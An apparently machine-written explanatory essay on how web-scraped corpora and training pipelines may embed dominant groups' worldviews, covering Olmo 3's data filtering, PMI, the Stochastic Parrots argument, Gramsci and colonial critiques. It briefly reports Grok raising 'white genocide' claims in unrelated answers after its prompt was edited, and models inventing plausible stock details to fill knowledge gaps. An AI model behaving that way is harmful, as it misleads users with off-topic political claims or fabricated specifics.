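# Hegemonic worldviews and embedded values in web-scraped training data

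## How web text becomes training data and how a model absorbs it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. It learns to do this from trillions of words, most of them from public web pages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Some countries, languages, classes and periods have put far more text online than others. Critics argue that models therefore pick up the outlook of socially dominant groups, which they call a hegemonic worldview, and present it as common sense. Embedded values, a related term, are the preferences and judgements that a model expresses because of how its makers trained it, without anyone asking it to adopt them. Other researchers doubt that web text explains as much as the critics think, since companies continue training a model long after it has finished learning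 from the web.

### From crawl to corpus

A model's corpus is the text developers train it on. Making one usually starts with a web crawl, in which a program automatically visits web pages and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, runs the largest public crawl and releases a new archive about once a month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, found that the archive covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample, because the crawler favours sites that many other sites link to. Baack also reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl.

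The largest companies mostly keep secret what they do with crawled text today. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, that the details of how closed models learn are not known. Companies that release open weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) don't necessarily release the training data, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out. A few projects do publish everything, including Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States. These models are small by 2026 standards, but their pipeline is the easiest to follow because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for nearly every step.

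The team started with 104 Common Crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the text from the page code. Simple rules then removed spam, pornography, pages of extreme length and pages full of symbols or repetition. Finally, a small program that guesses a page's language kept only pages with English text, which left 38.8 billion documents.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a project that builds corpora for languages other than English, reports that about 40 percent of Common Crawl documents are classified as English. The other 60 percent contain all of the crawl's documents for the rest of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

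The next step was to remove duplicates. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-duplicates, such as the same article under a different site's header, left 9.8 billion, and a last pass for repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Removing duplicates changes the proportions of the corpus, because a news agency story that two hundred sites reprinted word for word counts only once afterwards.

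The team then deliberately put some repetition back. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages enter the corpus, and the Olmo 3 classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled examples of good text, mostly explanations and chatbot conversations. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Jurafsky and Martin note that quality judgments in such filters are subjective. The team also adjusted the balance of topics by training many tiny models on different blends and using their test scores to predict which blend would do best. The resulting corpus consists mainly of web pages, but science, mathematics and software make up a far larger share of it than they do of the web.

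In the last step before training, developers add encyclopedias, books, academic papers and program code, which they trust more than the average web page. Web pages still make up 76.1 percent of the text in Olmo 3's final mixture, while academic PDFs make up 13.6 percent and code 6.89 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a library of free textbooks, together make up 0.04 percent. The mixture contains 3.15 billion web pages, about one in eighty of the documents the team started with. Other developers use different mixtures, and The Pile, an older open corpus, includes a large collection of books.

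### What prediction teaches

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining covered as many as 5.9 trillion tokens.

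Jurafsky and Martin list some sentences from which a model might learn by this method. One begins "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" and ends in "flowers", which teaches the model something about plants. Another, which says that the square root of 4 is 2, teaches it some arithmetic. A third begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". If the model meets enough sentences like this one, it learns that professors are men. The procedure rewards anything that helps the model guess the next word, so it doesn't distinguish facts about the world from the habits of the people who write about it.

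Pretraining pulls a model towards the proportions of its corpus. Suppose the pronoun after "The professor said that" is "he" 70 percent of the time and "she" the other 30 percent. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A model that gives each pronoun 50 percent has an average penalty of 1.00. One that gives "he" 90 percent averages 1.10, because it is penalized heavily whenever the word is "she". The average penalty is lowest, at 0.88, when the model gives "he" exactly 70 percent, so a model that was fairer than its text would score worse.

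The model's output can be more lopsided than these probabilities. To keep text from wandering, developers often make a model favour its likelier words by lowering a setting called temperature, which Jurafsky and Martin explain. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the professor's 70 percent probability of being "he" becomes 84 percent. If the program always picks the likeliest word, every professor is "he", although three in ten were "she" in the corpus.

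Researchers who want to know what a corpus could teach about a group need a way to measure which words keep company with which. The usual one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, traces it to work by Fano in 1961, which Church and Hanks later applied to pairs of words. For two words x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log2 [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

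where p(x) is the share of text windows (short stretches of, say, ten words) that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. The bottom of the fraction is how often the two words would meet by chance if they had nothing to do with each other. The top is how often they do meet.

In an invented example, "nurse" occurs in 1,000 of 1,000,000 windows and "she" in 100,000, so their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1. By chance, they would occur together in 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of the windows, which is 100. They actually occur together in 400, four times as many, so the PMI is log2(4) = 2. A score of 0 means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Each additional point means a doubling, and a score of −1 means that they occur together half as often as chance predicts.

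The same numbers allow a second reading, which ties PMI to the guessing game. "She" turns up in 10 percent of all windows but in 40 percent of the windows that contain "nurse". The word "nurse" therefore makes "she" four times as likely, and a model that has picked this up will guess better than one that has not. (Stereotypes in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, do tend to follow the PMI of their corpora, as Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found.)

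PMI runs high for rare words, a weakness that matters particularly for small groups. If a small community's name occurs in only 10 of the million windows and "theft" in 1,000, they would share 0.01 windows on average by chance. A single crime report that mentions them together then yields a PMI of about 6.6, far above the score for "nurse" and "she". Careful studies therefore set a minimum count. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), for instance, looked only at word pairs that occurred together at least three times. In SNLI, a well-known collection of short sentences by human writers, it found "wrestling", "poker", "suits" and "cars" among the words most strongly associated with men. PMI also doesn't account for what a sentence asserts, so "she is not a nurse" counts the same as "she is a nurse".

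### After the web

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text and does little else reliably. If someone types a question, it may reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin describe three steps. Developers first train the model on example instructions with good responses. Next, a human rater or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request, and developers train the model to produce the better kind. Finally, they give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

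The stages of training have become less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues ran a middle stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training. Other language models generated much of that text, including worked mathematics problems, questions with answers, and sample instructions of the kind once reserved for post-training. Web text still dominates by volume. Training the base model took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, and post-training took about nine.

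Each stage also involves different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people whose writing fills the crawl, mostly without their knowledge, from the annotators who rank a model's responses and the developers who choose the filters and training goals. An opinion in a model's output could come from any of these groups.

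### Authorship, depiction and opinion

Debates about whose outlook a model carries often conflate three things that researchers measure separately: authorship, depiction and expressed opinion. Authorship is who wrote the text, which researchers study by tracing pages to countries, languages, websites and, where possible, kinds of people. Depiction is how the text portrays a group, regardless of who wrote it, and researchers can measure it with pointwise mutual information (PMI). Expressed opinion is the set of views the model gives when asked. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of real respondents.

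In a hypothetical online forum for hospital staff, women write nine posts in ten. Their posts still call nurses "she" and surgeons "he", because on most of their wards the nurses are women and the surgeons are men. A company trains a model on the forum, then post-trains it with raters who prefer even-handed answers. The model answers "certainly" when asked whether men make good nurses, but when asked for a story about a nurse and a surgeon, it produces a female nurse and a male surgeon. Knowing the share of female authors would not have helped anyone predict the story, and knowing both that share and the pronouns in the posts would not have helped them predict the answer about male nurses.

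It is easy to slide from one to another. Jurafsky and Martin write that authors from the US and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training data, "which skews the resulting generation" toward that group's perspectives or topics. The first half of the sentence is about authorship and the second about output, and the step between them needs evidence of its own. (In the textbook's January 2026 draft the same sentence said "likely skews". By August the "likely" had gone.)

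### Seven social divisions

The evidence covers seven social divisions: race, gender, age, class, caste, religion and education. They leave different traces in text. English marks gender in its pronouns, so a program can count it easily, which is surely one reason gender has attracted so much research. Class and education are harder to detect because people seldom state them, and they show mainly in spelling, grammar and word choice. Race and religion often show in names, and race also shows in dialect.

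Caste will be the least familiar of the seven to many readers outside South Asia. A caste is a group that people are born into. Each caste has a fixed rank and is traditionally linked to certain occupations, and its members are strongly expected to marry one another. *Sima AIunty* (2026), a study of caste in AI matchmaking, describes the classical Hindu scheme of four ranked orders, or varnas: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and merchants) and Shudras (labourers). The Dalits, whom others used to call untouchables, and the Adivasis, India's tribal peoples, are outside and below all four.

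In daily life, the four varnas matter less than the castes and subcastes within them, the jatis, of which there are more than 3,000. A family's surname often indicates its caste. Caste is distinct from class, so a Dalit who grows rich is still a Dalit. Many Indian Muslims, Christians and Sikhs also have a caste. India's constitution of 1950 outlawed untouchability but not caste itself, and the state now sorts citizens into broad categories for affirmative action. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) puts the Scheduled Castes, who are mainly Dalits, at 25 percent of the population, the Scheduled Tribes at 9 percent and the Other Backward Classes, a large group of disadvantaged castes in the middle of the ranking, at 35 percent. The remaining Indians, about three in ten, are in the "General" category, which includes Brahmins and most other high-ranking castes.

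## The claim that web text carries the outlook of dominant groups

The best-known argument that web text favours dominant groups comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper predates ChatGPT and discusses models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which have long been superseded. The "parrot" is a language model, which the paper describes as stringing words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. The argument about training data doesn't depend on that view or on those models. Bender (2026) still summed it up in lecture slides as datasets "filled with hegemonic viewpoints & worse".

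### From people to corpus

Bender and colleagues give reasons, in six steps, to doubt the natural assumption that a collection as big as Common Crawl must broadly represent how people see the world.

1. Some people are online more than others. Younger people and people in developed countries have better access, so they supply more of the text.
2. People who are online don't contribute equally. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus by following links from the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey by Pew, an American polling organisation, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Among the people who write Wikipedia, surveys found only 8.8 to 15 percent women or girls.
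3. Platforms drive some groups away. On Twitter, the researcher Leslie Kay Jones documented cases in which the company suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Those who remain shape the platform to suit themselves, and it becomes less welcoming still.
4. Crawlers find well-linked pages more easily. Some older people in the United States and Britain write blogs about age discrimination, partly because they prefer blogs to social media for sensitive subjects. A crawler is less likely to reach such blogs than ones with more links.
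5. Filters remove more. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept crawled pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and nobody measured what else the filter threw out. The makers of C4, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, used a blocklist, a list of words whose presence gets a page removed. Most of its roughly 400 words concern sex. One is "twink", a slang word among gay men, so the list also removes pages that gay people write for one another.
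6. The text stays fixed while society changes. As Black Lives Matter, a movement against police violence towards Black Americans, grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and went back to update articles about earlier ones. A model that finished training before then keeps the older account. Bender and colleagues call this "value-lock", and add that movements the press ignores may never enter the corpus at all.

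"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that people with a hegemonic viewpoint are the most likely to have their text kept at every step, from taking part in online forums to the filtering of training data. It argues that, for American and British English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are therefore more common in the training data than in the population.

The first two steps are factual, though the Reddit survey describes the people who chose the links, and other people wrote most of the linked pages. Documented cases support the third step but don't establish how often it happens. The fourth is an inference. Baack's later finding that Common Crawl favours well-linked sites supports it, but Bender and colleagues didn't count the missing blogs. The blocklist in the fifth step is real, but its effect on gay writers was a prediction in 2021.

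The sixth step combines a fact, a forecast and a value judgement. The fact is that language changes. The forecast, by Bender and colleagues, was that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. This looks less persuasive now that Common Crawl publishes archives monthly, although old text remains in use because developers such as Olmo 3's team train on the older archives too. The value judgement is that the older wording is "less inclusive" and that its survival is a loss.

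Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper but objected that it presents such judgements as indisputable. Goldberg considers it at least as valid to want a model that reflects language as people use it, slurs included. For example, a model trained without any slurs could not recognise abuse. One reader replied under the post that unaltered web text is not a natural sample of how people use language either. If the first five steps hold, that reply is right, and reflecting the corpus is different from reflecting the language.

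### Why more text does not bring more viewpoints

Bender and colleagues title their discussion of the data "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", which is a point about sampling. If women wrote 15 percent of the pages on some part of the web, a crawl of 1,000 pages would contain about 150 by women, and a crawl of a million would contain about 150,000, which is still 15 percent. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct a skew in who wrote the pages or which ones the crawler found. Since pretraining pulls a model towards the proportions of its corpus, a larger crawl with the same skew pulls the model towards the same proportions.

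More training text can help a model write from more points of view. A model may learn little from 150 pages and a great deal from 150,000, perhaps enough to write from those women's point of view when a user asks for it. But more text doesn't change which viewpoint the model defaults to when nobody has asked for one.

Goldberg also objects that the argument shows size is not enough, but not that size is bad. A small model can learn the same prejudices from the same pages. But Bender and colleagues do have one objection to size itself, which they call documentation debt. A corpus can grow so large that nobody can work out afterwards what is in it. They propose that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget will cover.

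### Hegemony in Gramsci's sense

Bender and colleagues use "dominant" and "hegemonic" as if they meant the same thing, and define neither. The modern use of "hegemonic" comes from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a leader of the Italian Communist Party whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed in Italy. In the notes collected in *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, he argued that a ruling class in a modern western state relies on consent as well as force. Hegemony, in his account, is the "spontaneous" consent that most people give to the direction in which the ruling class leads society, because its position in the economy brings it prestige and trust. The state uses the police and the courts against those who withhold consent, and keeps them ready for a crisis in which consent fails.

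The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains that consent needs institutions to produce it. Schools, churches and newspapers carry the ruling class's outlook to everyone else, and Gramsci called the people who do this work intellectuals, using the word broadly. The outlook settles into what he called common sense, a jumble of beliefs that people take for timeless truths. Common sense also has a healthy core of practical "good sense", and a ruling class often has to give up some of its immediate interests to keep the others on its side, so Gramsci didn't think consent was all deception. But a tenant who believes there have always been landlords and always will be is unlikely to organise a rent strike. Gramsci therefore thought revolutionaries in the West had to win over the culture before they could take the state, a slow struggle he called a war of position.

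Hegemony is different from over-representation, where a group appears in a corpus more often than its share of the population would predict. Equal authorship would not remove hegemony, because if many poor people have come to believe that poverty is the fault of the poor, a corpus in which they wrote exactly their share would still contain that belief. A view can also be over-represented without being hegemonic. Racist forums may supply more text than their membership warrants, but few readers mistake the views there for common sense. The subtler examples in Bender and colleagues' paper fit Gramsci's idea better, such as the phrase "women doctors", which implies that doctors are men by default.

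Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, explicitly links this claim to Gramsci. He argues that the models learned from Wikipedia's editors, bloggers, forum users, journalists and academics, who as a group are WEIRD, a psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Zuckerman, who has blogged for two decades and helps lead Global Voices, a community that promotes writing from poorer countries, counts himself among them. His blog supplied about 400,000 tokens to C4 and ranks 42,458th among its sources. He says models now answer questions using these writers' values as common sense.

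Models also fill gaps in their training data with plausible details, which makes the gaps harder to notice. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's asks ChatGPT for story ideas. It does well with a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies stock details of a "developing world" city that would convince an American but not a Kashmiri. This is one user's experience, but it shows why Zuckerman worries more about plausible filler than about a missing answer, which would at least alert the user to the gap.

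Zuckerman's main evidence that these values are hard to remove is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. Musk wanted it to reflect his opinions, but it kept naming him as a leading spreader of misinformation. His staff rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and in May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that deeper methods had failed, but he gives no evidence that the company had tried them, and editing a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model. He also cites a test in which five models, including Grok, agreed with one another on nearly every disputed statement. But the statements included the age of the earth, on which models might agree simply because the evidence is overwhelming.

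The nightmare in Zuckerman's title is a loop in which models write text, people post it, and developers train the next models on it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a second route, in which users' own writing and thinking begin to follow the common patterns that models tend to produce. Gramsci held that hegemony is fragile and that teachers, priests and editors must constantly maintain it. Zuckerman fears that this maintenance will become automatic. He considers this likely but does not claim that anyone has measured it yet.

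### Two kinds of harm

A skewed corpus might harm people through the systems trained on it, and researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, a chatbot's stories might always make the cleaner an immigrant. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly, as when a program ranks immigrants' job applications lower.

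Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, used this distinction to sort 146 papers on "bias" in language technology from before May 2020. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others studied stereotypes because they might affect later tasks such as résumé sorting, but didn't test for those effects. Another 23 papers gave a vague reason for the work or none at all.

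They mainly object that such papers often do not say which behaviour is harmful, to whom, in what way and why. In one of their examples, some papers used "racial bias" for programs that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, while others used it for programs that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first problem is how text depicts Black people and the second is how a system treats text they write, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the other.

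Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state their reasoning and to work with the communities concerned. They also want representational harm to count even when it can't be shown to cause a material loss, such as a lost job, because beliefs about a way of speaking turn into beliefs about the speakers. African-American English has consistent rules of grammar, yet many Americans regard it as bad English. This prejudice harms its speakers in schools, in the search for housing and in court, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A program that marks the dialect as offensive adds to the prejudice.

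Bender and colleagues meet this standard better than most. They identify the people harmed as readers who encounter stereotypes of themselves and people whom other readers then discriminate against. They also describe an allocative harm, in which a model is part of a system that classifies people and its bias affects decisions without the user or the person concerned noticing. But they measured none of these effects, and "hegemonic" by itself doesn't specify which group dominates which. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that tests for bias usually start from categories that American law protects, such as race and gender, and that a tester working from that list will not think to look for caste.

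### If only some of the steps hold

One weak step among the six need not defeat the argument. The first five each change a group's share of the text, and their effects multiply. Suppose two groups are the same size, but the second loses half its text, relative to the first, because its members post less, and a further tenth at each of the other four steps. It ends up with about 25 percent of the corpus. Without the four smaller losses, it would still have only 33 percent. A step that favored the second group would undermine the conclusion. If the filter kept that group's pages at twice the rate of the first group's, and the other losses stayed the same, its share would rise to 42 percent.

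The effects of the steps multiply only if they fall on the same people, and often they don't. Poor access keeps out people in poor countries, Wikipedia's habits keep out women, weak links hide older bloggers, and the blocklist removes pages by gay writers. A young gay man in California passes the first two steps easily but loses pages at the fifth. The argument therefore gives no single dominant group whose share grows at every step, and evidence about one social division can't replace evidence about another.

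Which steps in the argument are true also determines who could address the problem. A developer can quickly rewrite a blocklist but can't crawl pages that people without internet access never wrote, so Bender and colleagues suggest borrowing from efforts to decolonize education, which turn to oral histories because written records overrepresent colonial views.

The argument is weakest in its final inference, from who writes to what they think. Bender and colleagues reason that privileged people write more than their share of the text, and that it "thus" contains their biases. But most men don't write misogynistic text, and young people may be more or less biased than older people. The paper's direct evidence of extreme content is a count from GPT-2's training data, which included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Without a comparable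 figure for the public, this count can't show that such views are more common in the training data than in the population.

Zuckerman largely agrees with Bender and colleagues about who writes the web, but he finds a liberal-leaning outlook in models, one that includes acceptance of climate science and is closer to his own than to Musk's. Both accounts may be right, since he describes finished chatbots after post-training and Bender and colleagues describe raw text. But one critic expects white supremacy from these writers and the other expects the values of a liberal blogger, so knowing who wrote the text is not enough to predict a model's opinions.

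## The colonial critique

Proponents of the colonial critique argue that European empires determined which people described the world and which were only described by others. They say this arrangement outlived the empires and that language models now inherit it from web corpora. The critique concerns what writers in these corpora share despite their political differences. Zuckerman's liberal bloggers and the white supremacists whom Bender and colleagues expected to find in the data would disagree about nearly everything, but most of them write in English, and most know a city like Srinagar only from outside.

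### What outlives colonial rule

The main concept, coloniality, comes from Aníbal Quijano's *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007), an essay the Peruvian sociologist first published in Spanish in the early 1990s. Direct European rule has ended almost everywhere, but Quijano argues that the hierarchies of race, knowledge and language it created are still in place, and he calls their persistence coloniality.

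On his account, the conquerors began by suppressing the ways conquered peoples produced and recorded knowledge, though they took over whatever was useful to them in mining, farming and engineering. They then imposed their own beliefs and forms of expression. They kept European learning out of reach at first, but later taught parts of it to some of the people they ruled, to draw them into colonial institutions. European culture became attractive because it gave access to power.

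The damage varied by region. In the Americas, where conquest, forced labour and disease killed enormous numbers of people, Quijano says the survivors of highly developed civilisations became peasants "condemned to orality". In Asia the old literate cultures survived, but even their own members came to rank them second. This part of the theory matters directly for web corpora because a crawler can only collect what people have written down.

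Race is also a product of conquest in this account. Earlier rulers had thought themselves better than the people they ruled, but Quijano argues that Europeans in the Americas claimed the difference was biological. They sorted people into "whites", "Indians" and "Negroes", and later extended the scheme to the rest of the world. They also assigned work by category, with wages for some and serfdom or slavery for others. Caste, which is older than European rule, fits this account badly. A typical bias test checks whether a model treats Black and white people alike. Following Quijano, one would first ask where the model got those categories, since it could pass the test while still sorting everyone on earth by them.

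Quijano thinks the same hierarchy shaped the European idea of knowledge, in which a subject studies an object. In his view, Europeans were the subjects and other cultures could only be objects. Edward Said, a Palestinian American literary critic, had made a similar case about books in *Orientalism* (1978). He argued that European scholars, novelists and officials built a body of writing about the Middle East and Asia so authoritative that nobody could write about the region without reckoning with it. In a passage reproduced on the Victorian Web, a teaching site, he says this writing allowed European culture to "manage" and "even produce" the Orient. A language model is in much the same position as a scholar who learned about Egypt mainly from earlier European books.

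The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak asked what happens when people at the bottom of such a hierarchy do express themselves. Her 1988 essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" takes the word "subaltern" from Gramsci, who used it for groups without access to power. The essay ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to an armed independence group and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. She expected people to assume she had killed herself over an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Decades later, her nieces still told Spivak that the reason was illicit love.

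Spivak first concluded that the subaltern cannot speak. In her later book *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, she calls this "an inadvisable remark" and attributes the failure to the audience, which could not hear or read what Bhaduri had done. The revision matters for training data because a corpus may contain someone's own account, but a model trained on it will mostly reproduce the usual version if that version appears on a hundred other pages.

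### Three claims about AI

Two papers from 2020 applied these ideas to AI, mainly to systems other than language models. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) groups its cases under oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Oppression covers automated decisions that extend old discrimination, such as predictive policing. Exploitation covers the use of poorly paid workers, many of them in former colonies, to label data for AI companies, and the testing of unfinished systems abroad. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out election tools in Nigeria in 2015, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Dispossession occurs when a few rich countries write the rules for everyone. The paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines in which Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented.

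Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, objects that technology companies treat people as raw material when they talk about "mining" a "data rich continent". One of her examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map Africa's population from satellite images. In her view, by calling this creating knowledge about the continent, the company made itself the authority on where Africans live. She also argues that imported systems bring foreign assumptions about what the problem is. Mammograms are a standard way to detect breast cancer in rich countries, but they do little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Birhane directs her criticism at the business model of the largest companies, not at AI in general or all AI from the West, and she praises a model by a Kenyan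 researcher and her team that detects disease in cassava plants.

Someone who calls training data colonial could mean any of three things:

- Extraction: companies in rich countries take data from people in poor ones and sell them the product.
- Language: models work best in English, Spanish or French because empires spread those languages.
- Description: what a model has learned about formerly colonised peoples comes mostly from what outsiders wrote about them.

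The complaint about extraction is chiefly about consent and money, and it reveals little about a model's outlook. If a company took a million pages of Swahili without asking, its model would still reflect the views of Swahili writers. The complaint is also in some tension with the one about language, because a company can't have taken much text in a language that hardly appears in the crawl. The two complaints need separate evidence, though both can be true of the same country, as when Kenyans label English data for a model that works badly in their own languages.

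All three claims rely on a contrast between the West and the people it colonised, but neither side has a single outlook. Mohamed and colleagues warn that a division into "West and the rest" oversimplifies people's lives. Spivak, quoted in the online guide Global Social Theory, argues that treating the West as self-contained ignores how imperialism produced it. If she is right, the critique needs only an unequal relation between writers and the people they write about, rather than two separate cultures. That relation can also exist inside a country. The line from Karl Marx that opens Said's book, "They cannot represent themselves; they must be represented", for example, was about French peasants.

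### Many speakers, little text

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) illustrates the language claim with Javanese and Icelandic. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000. Yet Javanese has a minimal presence on the sites that supply most training text, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large one.

To see how common such mismatches are, they gave each of 7,613 languages two scores. "Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely the language passes from parents to children. "Digitality" combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. After putting both scores on a common scale, they subtracted:

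representation = digitality − vitality

A negative result means that a language is weaker online than expected from the strength of its community of speakers. About 33 percent of languages scored high on both measures and 36 percent scored low on both. Another 6 percent were strong online despite weak communities of speakers, often because they have religious uses or historical prestige. The remaining 27 percent, about 2,000 languages, were weak online despite strong communities of speakers. Khanna and Li call these languages "Invisible Giants". They are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, whereas even small European languages tend to do well.

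The mismatch is more credible than the reported group sizes. Khanna and Li describe the Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which can't be true of most of them, because only about 400 languages have even one million. They say they split the languages at the median of each score, which should put half on the high-vitality side, but their percentages put 60 percent there. They acknowledge that people may use the Invisible Giants heavily in private messages, but that wouldn't help a model, since crawlers don't collect those messages.

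It is harder to establish whether colonial rule explains the mismatch, as Javanese and Icelandic show. Iceland was also under foreign rule, by Denmark, until the twentieth century, but Icelandic now has the backing of a rich state that teaches in it and pays for its preservation. Indonesian, not Dutch, dominates schools and newspapers on Java. It is a form of Malay that nationalists chose for their future state. Colonial history still matters, because Dutch officials had used Malay to run the colony.

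National elites can dominate a country's written record without foreign help. Quijano's account allows for this, since he describes imperialism after colonial rule as an association between the dominant groups of unequal countries, "rather than an imposition from the outside". According to the Postcolonial Web's *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, Spivak criticised even the Indian historians who set out to recover the voices of the poor, and wanted postcolonial intellectuals to see their own privilege as a loss.

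The problem also occurs within a single Indian language. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, note that many Indian languages have a formal written variety that differs sharply from everyday speech, and that training data comes mostly from the formal variety. Speech also varies by region. Kannada speakers call money *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad. Madva and colleagues add that most language models learn from translations of English datasets that come mainly from cities. More Kannada text of that kind would add the language to the training data, but not necessarily the worldview of people in a Kannada village.

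Many speakers want the dominant language anyway. A parent on Java may care much more about a chatbot's English than its Javanese, and in India the Dalit writer Chandra Bhan Prasad has campaigned for English as a way out of caste. Quijano answers that colonial power works partly by seduction, making people aspire to the rulers' culture. This is surely partly true, but if every preference for English counts as a sign of domination, no preference could count against the theory. People can choose English because they understand exactly how it benefits them.

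A better reply is that people aren't choosing freely while the alternatives are so poor. Khanna and Li describe a loop in which a model handles a language badly, speakers of that language switch to another one online, and the next crawl collects even less text in the first language. Researchers could test how much of the switching is preference by giving people an assistant that works equally well in both languages and seeing which language they use.

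### Outsiders' descriptions

The description claim has the most to do with a model's outlook, and Fukui (2026) provides figures for it in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*. Fukui, a psychiatrist at Kyoto University, scored 300 writing systems, living and extinct, on seven measures of digital support: tokens, Unicode (the standard that assigns every character a number), web text, language models' knowledge, text recognition in images, machine translation and keyboards. Only 29 had full support. Many of the others are extinct, but 44 of the 158 scripts still in use are not in Unicode.

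Fukui was able to measure how many tokens a model needs per character for 45 scripts, mostly using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible. With English set at 1, the median was 8.6. Adlam, which two Guinean teenagers invented in the 1980s for the Fulani language, scored 20.9, and Limbu, from the eastern Himalayas, scored 31.7. Since companies often charge by the token, Fukui concludes that a question in Limbu costs 31.7 times as much as the same question in English. This figure overstates the gap, because a Limbu character often holds both a consonant and a vowel, so the same sentence needs fewer characters than in English.

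Fukui traces the gap to empire in three steps. Heavier imperial intervention goes with fewer speakers (a coefficient of −0.68), more speakers go with more web text (1.08), and more web text goes with fewer tokens per character (−0.40). Multiplying the three coefficients gives an effect of about 0.29 for the whole chain. One uncertainty interval for this effect runs from 0.006 to 0.756, but a more conservative one runs from −0.044 to 0.667, which includes zero. Fukui calls the result suggestive. The evidence linking web text to tokens is much stronger. Speaker numbers alone explain 43 percent of the variation in token counts, and adding web text raises this to 79 percent.

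Fukui asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each script, such as whether Adlam runs from right to left. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3-mini come from three American companies, and DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese one. None is a leading model today, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Fukui checked the 12,000 answers against a database from an earlier project. Accuracy ranged from 74.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 81.5 percent for Grok-3-mini.

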